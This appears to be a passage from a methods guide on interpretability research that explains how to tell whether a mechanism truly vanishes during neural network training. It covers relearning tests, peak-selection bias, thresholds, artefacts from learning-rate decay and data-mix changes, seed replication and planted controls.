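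In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained a speech-recognition model with 109 million parameters on German for 8,400 updates, then switched abruptly to French. To measure how much German remained, they connected the model's audio encoder to the original German text decoder. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy fell to 25.9%, nearly the same as the 25.4% the model scored with shuffled audio. By the end, the model was as good at French as one trained only on French.

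They then trained it on German again until it reached 70% accuracy. It needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than a model that had learned English before French. The second comparison is essential because it shows that the advantage was not just the greater adaptability that varied training might give a network.

To locate the trace, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the German-to-French and French-only models, let the edges of each transplanted group adjust for 2,000 steps, and repeated the relearning test. Swapping the lowest four of the encoder's 12 layers reduced the advantage most, so the surviving trace was probably a set of low-level sound features rather than a dormant German recogniser.

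The relearning test distinguished the German-to-French model from the English-to-French control more clearly than comparing their internal representations did. Both models' representations were slightly more similar to a German-only model's than expected, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

Savings can also be specific to a single fact. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, such as the name of a fictional place's element. For each fact, one copy of the model learned the correct answer, a second saw the same names and answers, but never together, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three copies then trained on about 3,000 other facts.

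After 100 steps of this, the copy that had learned the correct answer relearned it fastest with all three random seeds. The copy that had learned the wrong answer was no faster than the one that had never seen the pair together, so practice with the question alone did not explain the result. Earlier learning saved less than one update, or about 18% of the roughly four needed to teach a completely new fact.

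The facts had not fully disappeared, though. The first copy still favoured the correct answer slightly more than the second did, and the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference. One harsher training recipe almost removed the difference in behaviour, but only by ruining the model. Both sets of experiments used small models and deliberately changed the training data, so they are weak evidence about mechanisms that fade during ordinary pretraining.

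In ordinary pretraining, it is hard to find a control network that never had the mechanism but otherwise resembles the final network. Singh and colleagues came close with a two-layer run in which they blocked attention to the previous token. That run ended with the same hybrid strategy as the ordinary run but never developed ICL. A researcher could remove the block and train both final networks on sequences that only ICL can solve. If the ordinary network learned faster across several seeds, its earlier ICL stage would have left a usable trace.

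## Ruling out false disappearances

Suppose a measure has a true value of 50 points throughout training, and each checkpoint's reading has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over 150 checkpoints, the highest reading will be about 5.3 points above the true value on average. The last checkpoint isn't chosen for its high reading, so its reading will average 50. A researcher who compares the peak with the end will therefore find an average decline of about 5 points in a mechanism that never changed. This error grows with the number of checkpoints. With only 20, it would be about 3.7 points.

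Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity over time. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study in which the researchers openly stated that they chose their time windows after looking at the curves, which is much like choosing a peak checkpoint from a plot.

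To avoid this, the researcher can choose the peak on one half of the test data and measure it on the other. If the measure is flat and the noise is independent, the second half will show no decline on average. Each half is noisier than the full set (2.8 points instead of 2), but the researcher can swap the halves, repeat the comparison and average the two results.

Splitting the test data doesn't help with fluctuations that affect both halves. Training keeps changing the weights, so a checkpoint can be slightly better or worse than its neighbours at a whole task. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. For this kind of noise, it is better to choose the peak checkpoint in one training run and measure the same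 checkpoint in runs with other seeds.

In the same study, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Across benchmarks, the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints was a good predictor of the spread between models with different initial weights (R² = 0.82) and between models with different data orders (R² = 0.86). A researcher with only one run can therefore use its last checkpoints to get a rough value for the margin ε. Scores may be noisier earlier in training, so checking the spread around the supposed peak is also worthwhile.

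Requiring several successive high values also helps, but only if the margin is wide enough. The table gives the expected number of false alarms from the flat measure over 150 checkpoints.

| Margin above the true value | Single high readings | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 23.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 points | 3.4 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

These figures assume independent noise. If neighbouring checkpoints tend to be high or low together, long runs of high readings are more common.

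### Components and baselines that cross a threshold

A component whose true score lies exactly on a threshold will be above it at about half of the checkpoints. Over 150 checkpoints, noise alone will make it seem to appear or vanish about 75 times. The usual sign of this is nearly equal numbers of gains and losses, as with the answer-specific heads that Hakimi and colleagues traced in OLMo-7B. Using two thresholds several standard deviations apart largely solves the problem. A component then counts as present once it passes the upper threshold and as lost only once it falls below the lower one.

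Another check is to repeat the analysis with different thresholds. When studying the turnover of induction heads, Xu varied the attention-ratio cut-off from 30 to 100. The overlap between the first and final sets of heads stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, so many heads changed at every cut-off tested, but the exact overlap is uncertain.

A component can seem to disappear when only the detection threshold has changed. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* contains an example from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The researchers divided the attention weights into groups and calculated a ratio for each, measuring how much of the group's next movement fell outside the directions of its recent movements. A low ratio means that the movement is predictable. They counted a group as predictable if its ratio was below the 5th percentile of a baseline created by shuffling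 weights between groups.

Between steps 19,000 and 20,000, the number of predictable groups fell from 51 to 3, but the median ratio hardly changed, from 0.9959 to 0.9952. The threshold had dropped from 0.9937 to 0.7201, apparently because about 1% of the weights were making large, coordinated movements. Shuffling spread these weights across the baseline groups and made those groups look predictable. When the researchers used single rows of the weight matrix as groups instead, predictable rows began to appear around step 20,000, just when the larger groups seemed to stop being predictable.

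The same thing could happen to a probe. If its accuracy stays at 60% while the shuffled-label score rises from 50% to 58%, most of the signal seems to vanish. Plotting the measurement and its baseline as separate curves shows which one moved. A fixed threshold avoids a moving baseline, but many results can pass it by chance. In the study's image models, 31.2% of small groups of weights passed a fixed threshold, about 25 percentage points of that by chance.

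### Runs that fall back across a threshold

A measure can also cross a threshold, stay on the other side for thousands of steps and then cross back. Truong encountered this when selecting checkpoints from the modular-addition runs, some of which dropped back below 95% test accuracy long after grokking. If the last checkpoint were saved during such a dip, the general algorithm would seem to have vanished.

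Truong developed the selection rule on five pairs of runs, then fixed it before training ten new pairs. The two runs in a pair shared a seed but had different weight decay. The rule worked as follows:

1. Keep only the steps before a run's test accuracy first reaches 95%, and leave out those where the overall size of the weights is within 5% of its starting value.
2. Divide the remaining steps into three groups by weight size and three by training loss, which gives nine cells.
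3. For each run, take the step closest to the centre of each cell.
4. Use a cell only if at least three seeds contributed to it at each level of weight decay.

Six of the nine cells qualified. The rule never used the response that Truong wanted to study, so a convenient result could not influence which checkpoints were selected. The word "first" in the first step also mattered, because a rule based on current accuracy would have treated 47 late steps, out of about 6,000, as if they came before grokking.

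To determine when a mechanism disappeared, the researcher needs to find the last time the measure fell to near its null level, rather than the first, because the measure must stay there until the end of the run. If that fall came only one or two checkpoints before the end, the mechanism may have weakened only temporarily. Averaging the last five checkpoints reduces independent noise by more than half, but only further training can reveal whether a longer decline is also temporary.

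### Changes in the training conditions or the test

Learning-rate decay makes the weights move less at each step, so measures of change tend to fall late in training. *PolyPythias* tests this by fitting probes for seven linguistic tasks and measuring the angle between the probes from consecutive checkpoints. The angle peaked at around step 2,000, when the learning rate was highest, then shrank to about 20 degrees, roughly following the learning-rate schedule. A late fall in the number of features that appear or die may therefore be due to smaller updates.

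Smaller updates can also create a false disappearance if the researcher plots the absolute size of an effect. Suppose ablating a head has no real effect, but noise gives readings with a standard deviation of 2 points early in training and 0.5 points late. The average absolute reading then falls from 1.6 to 0.4. Randomly chosen heads show the same decline, which helps identify the artefact, and averaging the signed readings removes it. If a decline remains, the researcher can test whether learning-rate decay caused it by forking the run when the effect peaks and holding the learning rate constant.

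A change in the training data can also make a mechanism seem to disappear. Suppose an attention head is active on 30% of the tokens in computer code and on nothing else. If the share of code in the training batches drops from 20% to 5%, the head's activity on those batches falls from 6% to 1.5% of tokens, even though it treats code as before. A sudden drop at the boundary between two stages of training is a warning sign of this error. Measuring every checkpoint on the same text prevents it. If the drop remains, the loss may be real, and a second training run, forked before the data changed and kept on the old mixture, can show whether the new data caused it.

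A decline across the whole model can look like the loss of one mechanism. In *PolyPythias*, average accuracy on standard benchmarks dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except the largest (410 million parameters). Earlier work attributes such drops to small models having too few dimensions for their large output vocabulary. A few control tests that don't depend on the suspected mechanism will show whether the decline is specific to it.

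The choice of test inputs can also bias results toward one period of training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models learn different examples of the same task at different times, even though most models use many of the same heads for all of them. Measurements on a handful of prompts may therefore peak at a step that isn't representative of the task in general.

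Selecting prompts by their results is more damaging. Suppose every checkpoint answers a random 60% of the prompts correctly. If a researcher keeps only the prompts that the peak checkpoint gets right and the final one gets wrong, about 24% remain, and accuracy on them falls from 100% to 0%. Such a set is useful for patching a behaviour back into the final model, but showing that the behaviour declined requires new prompts of the same type.

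### Testing many components at once

The bias from choosing a peak grows when the researcher also chooses the component. Measuring all 144 heads of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model at 150 checkpoints gives 21,600 readings. With the same 2 points of independent noise and no real effects, the highest reading would be about 8 points above zero.

One solution is a stricter margin. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, a single reading has to be 6.8 points above zero when testing one head and 9.2 points when testing all 144. A two-stage search can detect weaker mechanisms. The researcher uses one set of test data to pick, say, ten candidates and the checkpoint where each peaks, then measures only those ten on a new set of the same size. The margin for the second stage is about 5.2 points. Every head and measure in the first stage still belongs in the report, because readers can't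 judge the result without knowing how many the researcher tried.

### What should recur with another seed

A training run with a different seed should show the same behaviour rising and falling at a similar time, and the responsible components should do the same job, though their layer and head numbers may differ. In the small story model that Li and Sreedhar studied, for example, the critical head had a different number in each of two seeds.

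*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token developed along very similar curves in different seeds of the same Pythia model, but formed in quite different positions. Searching for the original head by its number could easily miss the corresponding head in another run, so it is better to repeat the entire search in each run with the same settings.

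Overlap between sets of heads also needs a chance baseline. For two sets of K heads chosen at random from N, the expected overlap, as a share of the heads in either set, is approximately K/(2N − K). With 16 heads out of 144, that is 0.06, so an overlap of 0.3 between seeds would be well above chance, even though most of the heads differ.

The ten runs per model size in *PolyPythias* show roughly how closely timing should match between runs. The paper uses a hidden Markov model to divide each run into five states based on statistics of its weights. In the 160-million-parameter model, the first change of state came at step 2,000 in every run, and the timing of each later change had a standard deviation of between 800 and 1,600 steps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the timing of each of the first three changes had a standard deviation of more than 20,000 steps, even with two unusual runs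 excluded. At that size, a mechanism that lasts 7,000 steps might vanish in one run before it forms in another.

Only those two runs had sudden spikes in training loss and returned to earlier states. Their weight statistics became unusual long before their accuracy dropped. Omitting such runs without saying so would make a result look more reliable than it is, so it is best to report them separately.

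Even ordinary runs answer some prompts differently. On two of the benchmarks, agreement between seeds levelled off at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A transient behaviour should therefore recur in the average over many prompts, but not necessarily on the same prompts.

The number of runs limits how general a claim can be. If a mechanism disappears for all five seeds, the share of all possible runs in which it disappears could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%. Yao and colleagues saw the leading agreement head change in six of ten runs, which is compatible with a share anywhere from 26% to 88%.

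Additional seeds protect well against chance, but not against every artefact. All the PolyPythias runs of a given size use the same learning-rate schedule and the same collection of text, so a false disappearance caused by either would probably recur in all ten runs.

### Planting a disappearance

A positive control shows whether a method can detect a known disappearance. The researcher trains a small model on data that supports a mechanism, then changes the data so that it no longer does. For an induction circuit, the early data could contain many repeated sequences. In the later data, a repeated token would never be followed by the same token as before.

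Removing the repeated sequences might not be enough, because training may leave an unused circuit in place. For example, the speech recogniser that Plantinga and colleagues switched from German to French kept a trace of German. Researchers therefore need to confirm each planted loss by ablation. Alternatively, they can disable the heads at a known step and keep them disabled as training continues. This guarantees the loss and when it happens, but a sudden loss is probably easier to detect than a gradual one.

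A useful design has 20 runs with a planted loss and 20 in which the data support the mechanism throughout. The analyst processes all 40 without knowing which are which. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, analysts similarly processed 12 image-model runs without knowing their settings. If the method finds 18 of the 20 planted losses, its detection rate is probably between 68% and 99%. If it raises no false alarms in the other 20 runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

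The runs in which no mechanism disappears are as important as the others, because interpretability methods can give convincing results when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent social emotions in a dead fish. It points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends testing each finding against a specific alternative. For an apparent disappearance, the obvious alternative is that the mechanism stayed the same while the measurements fluctuated.

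The planted losses should vary in size and duration, since a method that reliably finds a 30-point loss may miss a 3-point one. Truong used a similar positive control, though not for disappearances. Truong first tested whether 15 measurements of a checkpoint could identify checkpoints in other runs that would respond similarly to a temporary increase in weight decay. The measurements seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo tests did at least as well. Truong then added an artificial signal of increasing strength. The test detected it reliably only when it was nearly eight times as strong as the real signal, so the negative result rules out only a strong signal of that kind.

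The small transformers in which Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade would make another good control. The ability fades gradually and without any change in the data, which makes its loss more realistic than most planted losses. But the exact date of the loss is unknown, so these networks are better for testing whether a method detects a loss than how accurately it dates one.

### What to report

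A report of a vanished mechanism should contain:

- the size of the model, the checkpoints examined, and the learning rate and data mixture at each one;
- the measure, its null level, the margin and the required number of successive high values, with a note of which choices came before seeing the results;
- the number of components, measures and thresholds tried, including those that showed nothing;
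- the full curve, with the baseline plotted separately;
- the size of the peak on data or seeds that played no part in choosing it;
- the causal effect at the peak and at several of the last checkpoints, and the results of searching for the function elsewhere;
- the number of seeds that showed the disappearance, the number that did not, and any unusual runs;
- the detection and false-alarm rates from planted controls, with the sizes of the losses tested.
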